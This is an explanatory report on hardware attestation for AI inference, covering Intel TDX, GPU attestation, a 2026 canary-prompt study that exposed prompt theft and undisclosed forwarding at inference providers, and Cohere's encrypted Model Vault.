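# Hardware attestation of where AI inference runs and who runs it

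## What a hardware attestation proves and what it leaves out

In hardware attestation, a processor produces signed evidence about itself and the software running on it, so that a remote user can check both before sending sensitive data. It matters most in cloud computing, where customers run programs on machines owned by someone else. Companies that serve AI models use it for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. A prompt may contain a patient's history or a firm's unpublished accounts, and the sender cannot see the machine that processes it.

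Several companies may be involved in answering one request. Suppose a law firm in Hamburg sends a contract to an API for a summary. The request may go first to a gateway, which forwards it to an inference provider, the company that runs the model. The provider may rent its servers from an infrastructure operator, which physically controls them. The model may come from a developer that has no part in serving it, and the processor comes from a chip maker such as Intel or AMD. One firm can fill several of these roles. The infrastructure role can also be split between two companies. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the company that owns the hardware from the party that manages the host operating system. These are different companies when a tenant rents a whole bare server and installs its own host software.

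The law firm may want to know five things:

- Is the processor genuine?
- What software is running on it?
- Who operates the machine?
- Where is the machine?
- What happens to the contract and the summary?

Without attestation, all five answers are promises in somebody's terms of service.

### Isolation and measurement

An ordinary cloud server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine among many virtual machines and can read whatever they hold in memory. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can therefore read the prompts. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that prevents this by running code and holding data so that the machine's other software cannot read or change them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before sending them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

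A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In TDX, Intel software called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the confidential VM. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but the VM's memory has its own encryption key, and only the VM and the TDX module can read or write memory encrypted with that key.

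Isolation alone would do little for the law firm, since the operator could start a confidential VM whose software copies every prompt to a log. The processor therefore also records what it has loaded. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software and settings, a short number that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the input. TDX puts the hash of the VM's initial contents in a fixed field. For software that loads later it provides registers that a program can extend but never overwrite. To extend a register R with the hash m of a new component, the TDX module replaces its value like this (‖ means joining two strings end to end):

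R ← H(R ‖ m)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they load, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows what software it was computed from. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same binary, and can recompute the measurement and compare it with the attested one. That requires open code, which cloud platforms have not always provided. Rezabek and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Azure's paravisor, a software layer between the hypervisor and the guest's operating system, which was closed until Microsoft replaced it with an open one. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash is meaningful only when linked to something real, such as an audit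 or public code. It also recommends transparency logs, which are public records that nobody can edit unnoticed. A log prevents an operator from hiding that it deployed a malicious build, though it does not guarantee that anyone has read the code.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. For TDX, Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide includes the processor's microcode, several Intel loader modules and the TDX module in this base. The law firm has to add the operating system and the inference program inside the VM, because these handle the contract in plain text. The base excludes the hypervisor and the host operating system, which is the main attraction of TDX, but it is still large. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google engineers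 working with Intel, reports that Intel added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module between versions 1.0 and 1.5.

A separate chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps a similar record of how a machine booted. As the machine starts, firmware hashes each early component and extends the result into the TPM's boot registers (Platform Configuration Registers). The manufacturer gives every TPM a unique key pair, the endorsement key. The TPM derives further keys from it to sign the register values, and a certificate for the endorsement key lets a verifier trace the signature to the certificate's issuer. Many cloud machines offer only a virtual TPM, a software imitation whose security depends on the hypervisor under it. TDX does not need a TPM, but a cloud company can issue endorsement certificates for the TPMs in its own buildings, and Rezabek and colleagues use this to tie a confidential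 VM to a known data center.

### One request, step by step

The details below follow the specification that Intel (2023) published for its TDX attestation libraries. The law firm's software is the client.

1. The client picks a nonce n, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the server.
2. Software inside the confidential VM creates a key pair. The private key stays in the VM's encrypted memory. The software hashes the public key pk together with the nonce and passes H(pk ‖ n) to the TDX module, for a field that the VM may fill as it likes.
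3. The TDX module combines this value with the VM's measurements. A processor instruction adds the measurement of the TDX module itself and a code that authenticates the whole. Only certain programs on the same machine can check that code, so the report is not yet of any use to an outsider.
4. One of those programs is the quoting enclave, which Intel writes and signs and which runs in SGX, an older kind of Intel TEE. It checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed attestation report a quote.
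5. The server sends the quote and pk to the client.
6. The client checks the quote. Only if every check passes does it encrypt the contract to pk and send it.

The attestation key in step 4 needs backing of its own, because the quoting enclave generates it on the machine. A second Intel enclave signs a hash of its public half with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which that enclave alone can derive from the processor. The PCK is unique to the processor and its firmware level, and Intel publishes a certificate for it. The links run in this order:

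Intel's root certificate → PCK certificate → attestation key → quote → H(pk ‖ n) → pk

If they all hold, the client knows that pk came from a confidential VM with the listed measurements, on a processor that Intel recognizes, and that the VM's software asked for the report after the client chose n. These are the parts of the quote that matter most:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 48 bytes | Hash of the VM's initial contents |
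| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | Runtime registers. By convention the virtual firmware extends RTMR0 and RTMR1, and the operating system and applications extend RTMR2 and RTMR3 |
| REPORTDATA (also report_data) | 64 bytes | The free field, here H(pk ‖ n) |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version numbers of the TDX components, in effect the firmware version |
| TDATTRIBUTES | 8 bytes | Settings of the VM, including a debug flag |
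| PPID | 16 bytes | Platform identifier. It belongs to the certification data that accompany the report, and Intel's verification library extracts it |

According to Rezabek and colleagues, AMD's SEV-SNP measures the VM only at launch and has no equivalent of the runtime registers.

### What each check prevents

The verifier is the party or program that compares a report with a policy, and in the example it is part of the client. Intel's guide lists four checks: the certificate chain, the firmware level, the measurements and the free field. Intel's verification library performs only the first two. Its success code confirms that a genuine, protected VM produced the quote, but the caller must still check the measurements and the free field.

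Anyone can write a file in the right format and sign it with their own key, so the client has to check that the signing key has a certificate chain to Intel's root certificate. The client also has to check Intel's revocation lists, because a signature made with a leaked key looks valid until Intel revokes the key. It has to confirm the identity of the quoting enclave as well, because TDX permits enclaves from other authorities, whose signatures Intel does not back.

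A genuine processor can run firmware with a known vulnerability. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in the TDX module that let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM. The flaw was in the latest production release when they reviewed it in mid-2025, and Intel has since fixed it. A client that ignores version numbers would accept a machine without the fix, and that machine's operator could read the contract. Intel aims to publish such security updates twice a year. When a machine is behind, verification still passes, but the library marks the platform as out of date. The client then decides how long a grace period to allow. Intel leaves this choice to the client because operators cannot patch every server on the day an update comes out.

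A client that doesn't check the software measurements learns only that some program is running in a real confidential VM, and that program could be logging every prompt. Phala, which sells attested cloud computing, describes a "quick" verification of this kind on its documentation page *Attestation Fields*. It covers the free field and the hardware but leaves the software measurements to more thorough levels. The client also has to check the debug flag, because the host can read the memory of a VM in debug mode even when the measurements are correct. Intel therefore tells verifiers to reject any quote with a debug flag set.

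The client computes H(pk ‖ n) from its own nonce n and the key pk that it received, and compares the result with REPORTDATA, the quote's free field. Without the nonce, a server could replay an old quote, perhaps from before somebody replaced the software. If pk were missing from the hash, an attacker between client and server could forward a genuine quote with the attacker's own key. The client would then verify the genuine machine but encrypt the contract to the attacker.

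These last two checks depend on each other. The software in the VM chooses what goes in the free field, and the signature shows only that this VM asked for those 64 bytes. Whether the private key stays inside the VM depends on how the program behaves, so the client can be only as sure of this as it is of what the code behind the measurements does.

It also matters who runs the verifier. Any party can verify a quote, and cloud customers can delegate this to a service such as Intel's Trust Authority or Google Cloud Attestation, though Swidowski and colleagues insist that the customer must own the resulting decision. If the gateway or the inference provider does the checking and tells the law firm that the check passed, the firm is relying on that company's word again. Checking must also have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a verifier that only stores reports in a log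 nobody reads does nothing for security. In the example, the client does not send the contract if the check fails.

A quote from the main processor covers the virtual machine on that processor. Large models run mostly on GPUs, which need their own attestation. A model's weights are data, so they appear in the measurements only if the measured software hashes them when loading them.

### The manufacturers' threat model

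A threat model defines which attackers a system should withstand. The one for TDX assumes that the attacker controls all of the host's software. Swidowski and colleagues list the hypervisor, the operating system, the BIOS and other virtual machines among the components that may be hostile. TDX is meant to protect confidentiality and integrity even then, so an operator should not be able to read what passes through the service. The operator can still shut the service off, because TDX does not protect availability and a hypervisor can always refuse to give the VM memory or processor time.

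Software on the host can still observe the VM from outside. In their TDXRay work, researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google reported that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a confidential VM by watching its patterns of memory access. In its *TDXRay* (2026) announcement, Intel leaves the defense to developers of the software inside the TEE, who should follow its guidance on such leaks. AMD considers the same techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model in its *TDXRay* notice. The law firm therefore needs an inference program that does what it claims and is carefully written. A measurement is evidence of careful writing only if somebody competent has reviewed the code.

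Intel and AMD both exclude active physical tampering from what they protect against, though memory encryption does help against passive methods, such as removing the memory modules and analyzing them elsewhere. In 2025 two research teams attacked SGX on servers with Intel processors using interposers, small circuit boards placed between the processor and its memory. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption is not meant to stop such attacks, since it offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical access. That October, another attack of this kind reached newer memory. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

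The excluded attacks are practical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forged a TDX measurement with a device that takes minutes to install. Descriptions written for buyers do not always reflect this. For instance, RAND's page repeats a digital-asset custodian's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which neither Intel nor AMD claims.

### Operator and place

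Because attestation's guarantees exclude physical tampering, the operator's identity matters for security. A quote is good evidence about a machine only if nobody has tampered with it, which depends on who has physical access. Intel acknowledges this by advising relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. Yet Rezabek and colleagues write that attestations prove "what code is running" but not "where it is running". In the example, the inference provider knows which cloud it rents from, but the quote gives the law firm, which has the most to lose, no evidence of this.

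Some fields can hold information about the owner or location, but they don't prove it. TDX's MROWNER field is for an identifier of the VM's owner, but whoever creates the VM chooses the value, and Phala's documentation describes the configuration and ownership fields as usually all zeros. Another optional field lets the quoting enclave add context about itself, and Intel's specification mentions "customer, geography, network" as possible contents. The PCK signature covers that field, so nobody can alter it afterwards, but the enclave does not measure its position, so a country name there would be a label that someone supplied.

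The PPID is more promising. It is unique to the processor, and Intel's specification suggests using it for "platform ownership checks". Like a serial number, it can show a client that two quotes came from the same machine, but to link that machine to a company or building, the client needs a list from someone who knows where it is. Intel may not have such a list. Operators must register each platform with Intel before it can produce quotes, but the registration data describe processors and keys, and operators can, under Intel's guide, move the data in a file from a server with no internet connection to a machine that has one. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which platform certificates they hold, so that customers can tell whose machine they have reached. Customers then have to rely on the owner's statement and whatever reason they have to believe it.

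| What the user wants to know | What a standard report establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the processor genuine? | Yes, through signatures that lead to the manufacturer's root certificate | Whether someone has tampered with the hardware or extracted its key |
| What software is running? | Yes, as hashes of what the confidential VM has loaded | What the hashes stand for, if the code is neither public nor audited |
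| Who operates the machine? | Nothing. The PPID is a number without a name | The inference provider, the host's manager and the owner of the hardware |
| Where is the machine? | Nothing | The building, the country and the physical security |
| What happens to the data? | Nothing directly. A reader of the measured code can work out what it does with a prompt | Anything that happens outside the VM, for example at a gateway that receives the prompt in plain text |

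## The 2026 Dragos study: hosting and privacy claims tested with marked prompts

An inference service without attestation can offer customers a published policy and perhaps a privacy setting. A common example is zero data retention (ZDR), in which the provider promises not to store prompts or answers after serving a request. In 2026 the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos tested such promises from outside, using prompts that would reveal whether anyone had read them. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

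### How a marked prompt works

From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and login credentials that Dragos had put nowhere else. Security researchers call such planted secrets canary tokens. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the tokens included DNS names and keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action.

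Dragos recorded the model, route and privacy setting for each prompt, then monitored its own web servers and the AWS logs. If a secret turned up, Dragos could trace it to the one prompt that had carried it, and knew that a person or program had read that prompt or a copy.

One alarm doesn't show which company leaked the prompt. If the request passed through a gateway, a reseller and a host, any of them could be responsible, so the tester has to compare many requests. If secrets sent to the same host by different routes all leak, the host is the likely source. The type of secret also matters, because software opens links for ordinary reasons. A model with web search may follow a link to answer a question, and a security filter may check one for malware. An attempt to log in with somebody else's AWS key is much harder to explain innocently.

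### Theft at three providers

Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Dragos has not named the providers.

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each in exactly one request. The attackers stole every request from those windows. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attackers used some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to add new users to keep access, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both at almost the same time from a single rented server.

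The planted prompts traveled alongside real customers' requests. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the customers' requests too, though it could observe this only for its own prompts.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived at the provider. KBY Technologies notes that this is an unconfirmed interpretation of the pattern. If it is right, a retention setting could not have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider would have applied it. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches did carry a ZDR flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

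The same pattern would matter for a service that uses confidential VMs. If the provider decrypts requests on an ordinary front-end server before passing them to the protected machine, an attacker on the front end can read everything, even though the protected machine's attestation remains valid. To prevent this, the client in the earlier example encrypts its contract to a key whose private half exists only inside the VM.

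### Resale and undisclosed forwarding

Other leaks required no break-in. On an inference marketplace, sellers offer to run models and requests go to the cheapest offer. Dragos found sellers who listed models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. Dragos did not name the marketplace.

These sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, working from a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand on Dragos's test servers. The same machine tried several of the planted AWS keys.

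Dragos had sent one of those keys only through a gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this. Customers could not have learned from the privacy policies of the gateway or its listed providers that a stranger with a home connection might answer their requests.

To find out how common such hidden steps are, Dragos developed a tracing method that Moore compares to traceroute, the standard tool for listing the machines a network packet passes through. Some requests include the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that downloads the image reveals its network address and the time of the download. Other requests contain small deliberate errors. Each gateway that receives an error message from the next system tends to wrap it in its own message, so the reply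 that reaches the sender contains traces of the whole chain.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system that it could not identify. Such a system may be legitimate, such as a rented server or a network service that the provider uses openly under another name, but the customer still doesn't know who operates a machine that may handle the prompt. Dragos also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every prompt before it reaches the model.

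### Prompts that reached the model's developer

A Chinese AI lab, unnamed in Moore's post, fetched the secret links from more than half of the marked prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds among requests set to ZDR or "no data collection", so those settings evidently did not prevent the fetching. These requests may have gone to different endpoints (the entry points that a provider offers for a particular model), so the higher share does not show that the lab took a special interest in private requests.

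Dragos also sent prompts to US hosting companies that resell the lab's models, and those prompts triggered the same link-fetching system. This result bears most directly on hosting claims, because a customer who wants to use a Chinese model without letting the developer see their data would naturally buy it from an American host. For these prompts, that didn't work, because at least the links in them reached the lab.

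This could have happened in two ways. The host may run no model and pass each request on to the developer's API, or it may run the model on its own servers and send the developer copies or logs. The fetch looks the same in both cases. It also doesn't show which country the model ran in, because the machine that opens a link may not be the one that computes the answer.

Later disclosures support forwarding as the explanation. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which Dragos identified the Chinese company MiniMax as having exposed confidential data from users who had opted out of storage. MiniMax had published its own notice on November 24. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, summarizes the notice as saying that a security monitoring system at MiniMax had extracted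 links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax says it has deleted the stored links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. It also says that it recorded only links and IP addresses, and that it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had gone to third parties.

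Companies do scan links for malware, so an automatic scanner is a plausible explanation for fetching on this scale, but it explains some of Dragos's other observations less well. A program for downloading code repositories, running on another company's cloud, later tried to copy private repositories mentioned in the prompts, and only for this lab's models. Also, 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it.

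Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link to the provider, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest. A log of complete links, such as the one MiniMax describes, would have been enough, so The Hacker News and KBY Technologies go a little too far in taking this as evidence that the full prompt was still in storage. The people in the chat may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint, but even so, part of the prompt was in storage more than three weeks after the request.

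A large US provider also returned to an old link, as Chinese companies had. According to The Hacker News, Dragos sent one marked request to the provider's search endpoint, and the provider's crawler was still visiting the link over two months later. A search endpoint may need to open a link once to do its job, but returning after two months requires that somebody keep the address.

### What the companies did next

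On November 22, OpenRouter, a gateway to many outside providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, taken 125 endpoints off its ZDR list and notified all customers who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter removed some of the endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. It had not named the three removed providers by December 1, and it is unclear whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

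OpenRouter had to act on its list because of how the ZDR setting works. Setting `provider.zdr` to true restricts the gateway to endpoints on the ZDR list. A second setting, `provider.data_collection`, defaults to "allow", and changing it to "deny" excludes providers that may store data. Both settings only choose among providers and change nothing on the server that eventually receives the prompt, so they protect the customer only as far as the provider keeps its promise and passes the request to nobody else.

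OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously and to check network paths for forwarding to third parties. It will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint to the list. Only the validation would add new evidence, since assurances of this kind had already failed.

OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from three providers. Novita's notice is about privacy and requests to MiniMax models, and Together's is about leaked prompts from June and July. The third is from Phala, where an attacker could read requests even though the service runs inside TEEs. Atlas Cloud, another company that resells MiniMax models, told customers who had used some of them on its platform to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

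A separate case came to light ten days before Moore's post, when Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, wrote to customers on November 9 that attackers had obtained some of their conversations with its AI assistant. The attackers took the conversations from Fireworks AI, an inference provider that Notion used to serve open-weight models and to classify chats for a feature called Insights. Notion reported in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, though this offers less protection when the text itself contains a client's name or a password.

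Fireworks had promised Notion by contract that it would keep no data. While investigating the breach, Notion learned that Fireworks had kept some anyway, according to a Notion help page cited in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). Fireworks says in its update on the attack that its inference service stores nothing by default and was not affected. The update does not discuss Notion, so it remains unclear how Fireworks came to have the transcripts.

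The attackers had first broken into a cloud company that ran development machines for Fireworks, on October 23, and they reached those machines the next day. Notion's chat users therefore depended on at least three companies, and had probably heard of only one of them. On November 2 Fireworks reported that the attackers had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and it confirmed the final set only on November 8. Notion learned of the retention only because somebody stole the data, even though it is a large customer with a contract and a security team.

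Dragos advises customers to choose the upstream providers themselves, check that a privacy setting really changes where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Dragos thinks that dealing directly with a major provider exposes data less than any other hosted service, although that provider can still suffer a breach or share data under an agreement. Running a model oneself avoids this exposure, but Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

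### Why silence proves nothing

A marked prompt can show that a promise was false, but it can't show that a promise was kept. Suppose that a provider or an intruder stores a share p of all requests, and that someone tries out a stored secret, in a way the tester can see, with probability u. If the requests are independent, the chance of no alarm after n prompts is

P(silence) = (1 − pu)ⁿ

If a provider stores every prompt (p = 1) and one stored secret in 10,000 is ever used (u = 0.0001), a tester who sends 1,000 marked prompts will detect nothing about 90% of the time. Sending more prompts gives a tighter bound on the product pu, but not on p or u separately. If n prompts produce no detections, the tester can say with 95% confidence that pu is below roughly 3/n. However many prompts the tester sends, the test can't distinguish a provider that stores nothing from one that stores everything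 and never uses the secrets, because pu is zero in both cases.

u can be small for many reasons. A company that keeps prompts to train its models has no reason to log in with a key it finds in them. A thief looking for unpublished accounts or draft contracts can read those without trying the keys, and a careful thief will suspect that they are bait. A marked prompt among the transcripts at Fireworks, for example, would have raised no alarm while they sat in storage.

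The assumption of independence is also generous, because the keys stolen in the largest breach all came from a few short windows in late October. A tester who sent prompts to that provider in another month might have found nothing. A test that stops after a week also misses late alarms, such as the link that surfaced after 24 days. Now that the method is public, a dishonest provider can look for prompts that resemble tests and handle them more carefully.

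For the same reasons, Dragos's figures don't show what share of providers mishandle data. Three breaches is a minimum, since the services that triggered no alarm may be careful, or they may have kept every prompt without anyone trying a key.

### Other tests from outside

Route tracing, which looks for other machines on the path, has a similar limit. It finds only systems that download the image or add something to an error message. A forwarding service can avoid both by removing the image link and replacing every error with a generic one. It can also download the image through a proxy, so the tester sees the proxy's address. A clean trace therefore doesn't rule out an extra party, although an unexpected address is evidence of one.

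Response time limits how far away the machine that replied can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the user and that machine. A reply to Hamburg cannot have come from Beijing, some 7,400 km away, in less than about 74 milliseconds. But a large model often needs several hundred milliseconds to produce its first word, which is enough time for a request to travel to another continent and back. A quick reply may also come from a gateway near the user that has not yet received anything from the model.

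Response times can reveal some kinds of storage better than marked prompts can. Many providers temporarily cache intermediate results from a prompt so that they can process another prompt with the same opening faster. A tester can send a long prompt from one account, send it again from another, and see whether the second reply starts sooner than it would for a new prompt. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical tests of this kind and found that seven API providers, including OpenAI, shared these caches between users. Unlike a marked prompt, this test does not depend on anyone misusing what is stored. However, it detects only this type of temporary storage, and can't detect a log file on a disk because the file doesn't affect response time.

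Statistical tests can also check which model answered. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, for example open weights running on the tester's own machine. Both the trusted copy and the API answer the same prompts many times, and the tester compares the two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

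MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and k scores how similar two texts are. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from one source, and the expression is zero apart from chance variation. A value too large to be chance means the API is serving something else. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected various alterations with a median power of 77%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to commercial APIs for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Not all 11 are necessarily dishonest, because a provider may have compressed the weights to save memory (quantization), and some providers disclose this.

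A provider that expects such tests is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined several evasions, including quantization, sending a random part of the traffic to a cheaper model, and recognizing benchmark questions and answering them with the real model. They found that tests based on text alone are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives each possible next token, allow a stronger test, but many APIs do not return them. Cai and colleagues suggest TEEs as a solution.

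Even a perfect test of which model is running would not show who runs it or where. The same weights and settings give the same distribution of answers in Frankfurt as in Shanghai, and a host that secretly forwards requests to the model's developer would get the best possible score. A TEE doesn't automatically prove which model is running either. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six TEE-based inference systems in which verification could succeed even though the model was not the one the user had approved.

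## Cohere's encrypted Model Vault: attested inference on cloud GPUs

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses, sells hosted inference that customers can check with attestation before they send a prompt. The service is an encrypted tier of Model Vault, a dedicated platform that Cohere runs for each customer. Cohere launched Model Vault in January (Cohere, *Introducing Model Vault*, 2026) and added the encrypted tier, which runs inside TEEs, on September 16. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) quotes Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, as saying that no one, "including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator", can see customer data.

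The choice of models is still limited. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, each runs on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Apart from customized models, the only generative Cohere model on the list is for code. The Hamburg law firm would probably use an open model, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS or Alibaba's Qwen, to summarize its contract.

### The path of a prompt

The law firm has to call an encrypted vault through a small program on its own machine, which Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* refers to as the OHTTP proxy. OHTTP (Oblivious HTTP) is an internet standard for encrypting a web request so that intermediaries can pass it along but only the final recipient can read it. The firm can run the proxy as a container, which existing software can call at a local address, or build it into its own program as a Python package.

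The proxy runs the checks described earlier for a single request and only then encrypts the contract with an OHTTP public key. The matching private key stays inside the confidential VM.

| Where the contract is | Its form | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's application and proxy | Plain text | The firm, and any software it runs there |
| Network and load balancer | Ciphertext, with readable routing headers | Nobody, though Cohere and the cloud company see the model name, size and timing |
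| Confidential VM | Plain text inside the TEE | The measured software in the VM |
| Link between processor and GPU | Ciphertext | Nobody on the host |
| GPU | Plain text | The inference program and the GPU's firmware |
| Return path | Ciphertext | Nobody until the firm's proxy decrypts the summary |

The table assumes that the hardware works as intended. The remaining risks in Cohere's *Security Model* include side channels and attacks that need deep physical access to the machine. The document also lists Cohere among the parties the customer does not have to trust.

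Cohere writes the proxy, which handles the contract in plain text, so the firm still has to trust Cohere unless somebody else has read the proxy's code and the firm runs the version they read. Cohere's sample command fetches the latest version. For production, Cohere advises customers to name a specific version, so that the proxy updates only when they choose.

Cohere also offers to run the proxy itself for demonstrations. The customer then installs nothing, but the contract reaches a Cohere server in plain text before it is encrypted. Cohere keeps the option off by default and warns that it requires trust in Cohere.

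A busy vault runs several copies of a model, each in its own VM, and any of them must be able to decrypt a request, so the VMs share their OHTTP keys. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, a VM gives its keys only to VMs that have passed attestation. The VM that decrypts the contract may not be the one whose evidence the proxy checked. In that case, the law firm relies on the measured software in the checked VM to have verified the other one properly. A bug in that software could give the keys to an unprotected machine.

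### Why the GPU needs its own report

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, so the GPU signs its own report. NVIDIA embeds a unique secret key in each H100 during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key, so a verifier can trace the signature back to NVIDIA.

The report has to show that the GPU is in confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory and exchanges data with the confidential VM over an encrypted link. The VM and the GPU set up this link with SPDM, a protocol that hardware components use to authenticate each other and agree on session keys. The H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package and relies instead on blocking outside access to it, although Cohere mentions memory-encryption keys for both the GPU and the processor.

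According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the GPU must have started with secure boot enabled and debug mode off, and its firmware measurements must match reference values signed by NVIDIA. The result of the check also includes the driver and firmware versions.

An operator with two machines can deceive a verifier that accepts the processor's report and the GPU's report separately. Suppose machine A runs a genuine confidential VM, but its GPU is in debug mode, so the operator can read the GPU's memory. Machine B has an H100 in confidential mode. The operator sends the verifier the processor's report from A and the GPU's report from B. Both signatures are valid and both sets of measurements match. The contract then goes to machine A, where the operator reads it from the GPU.

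The two reports therefore have to refer to each other. One way is to derive the GPU's challenge, the number that it must include in its signed report, from the processor's report c:

g = H(c)

The verifier rejects a GPU report that the operator collected earlier or for another VM, because it contains a different g. Prem, which also sells confidential inference, describes this kind of binding, in which the GPU's challenge ties its evidence to the report on the confidential VM. Prem's verifier also rejects duplicate GPUs when several serve one model. Otherwise an operator with one protected GPU and seven unprotected ones could present the protected one eight times.

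The operator could still defeat the challenge by forwarding g to machine B and returning B's answer, so the software inside the confidential VM has to prevent this. If the software requests the GPU's report over the SPDM link and refuses to use any GPU that fails the check, the GPU that signed the report is the one that will receive the contract. A verifier can tell that the software behaves this way only from the processor's measurements, so a GPU report is of little use without them.

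Cohere calls its evidence "composite" and states that the VM and the GPU authenticate their link, but it doesn't document how one's attestation report refers to the other's. A customer's security team would want to find that reference in the source code.

### Who checks the evidence

Cohere uses one of two verification models, depending on the processor. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* takes the models' names from an architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

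On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background-check model, in which the law firm's proxy is the verifier. The proxy sends the vault a new nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it against AMD's certificates and a policy. For the GPU, the proxy uses an online NVIDIA service, which compares the GPU's measurements with reference values and signs a verdict.

On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. The confidential VM sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. If the evidence matches the policy, Intel issues a signed token, which the VM presents to the proxy. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the token's expiry time and the link to the OHTTP key, but it doesn't appraise the evidence.

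With the passport model, the law firm has to trust not only Intel's processor but also a service Intel runs, including its staff, software and signing key. Someone who controlled that service could issue a token to a machine that had failed the check. To reduce this risk, customers can submit a token to Intel and receive SGX quotes showing that the programs that issued it were unmodified. The quotes help against a dishonest employee at the service, but they help less if the weakness is in SGX, since they depend on SGX too.

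In the passport model, Intel chooses the nonce, so the proxy can confirm only that the evidence was new when Intel checked it. Cohere says a token lasts a few minutes. If something changed on the machine just after Intel's check, the proxy could keep accepting the old token until it expired.

Checks are not continuous in the background-check model either. At launch, Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once at startup or on every request. According to the documentation, the proxy makes a check whenever it fetches a key, then uses that key for a while. Prem similarly reuses a successful check for 30 seconds. Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to each response, but the certificate arrives after the vault has received the prompt.

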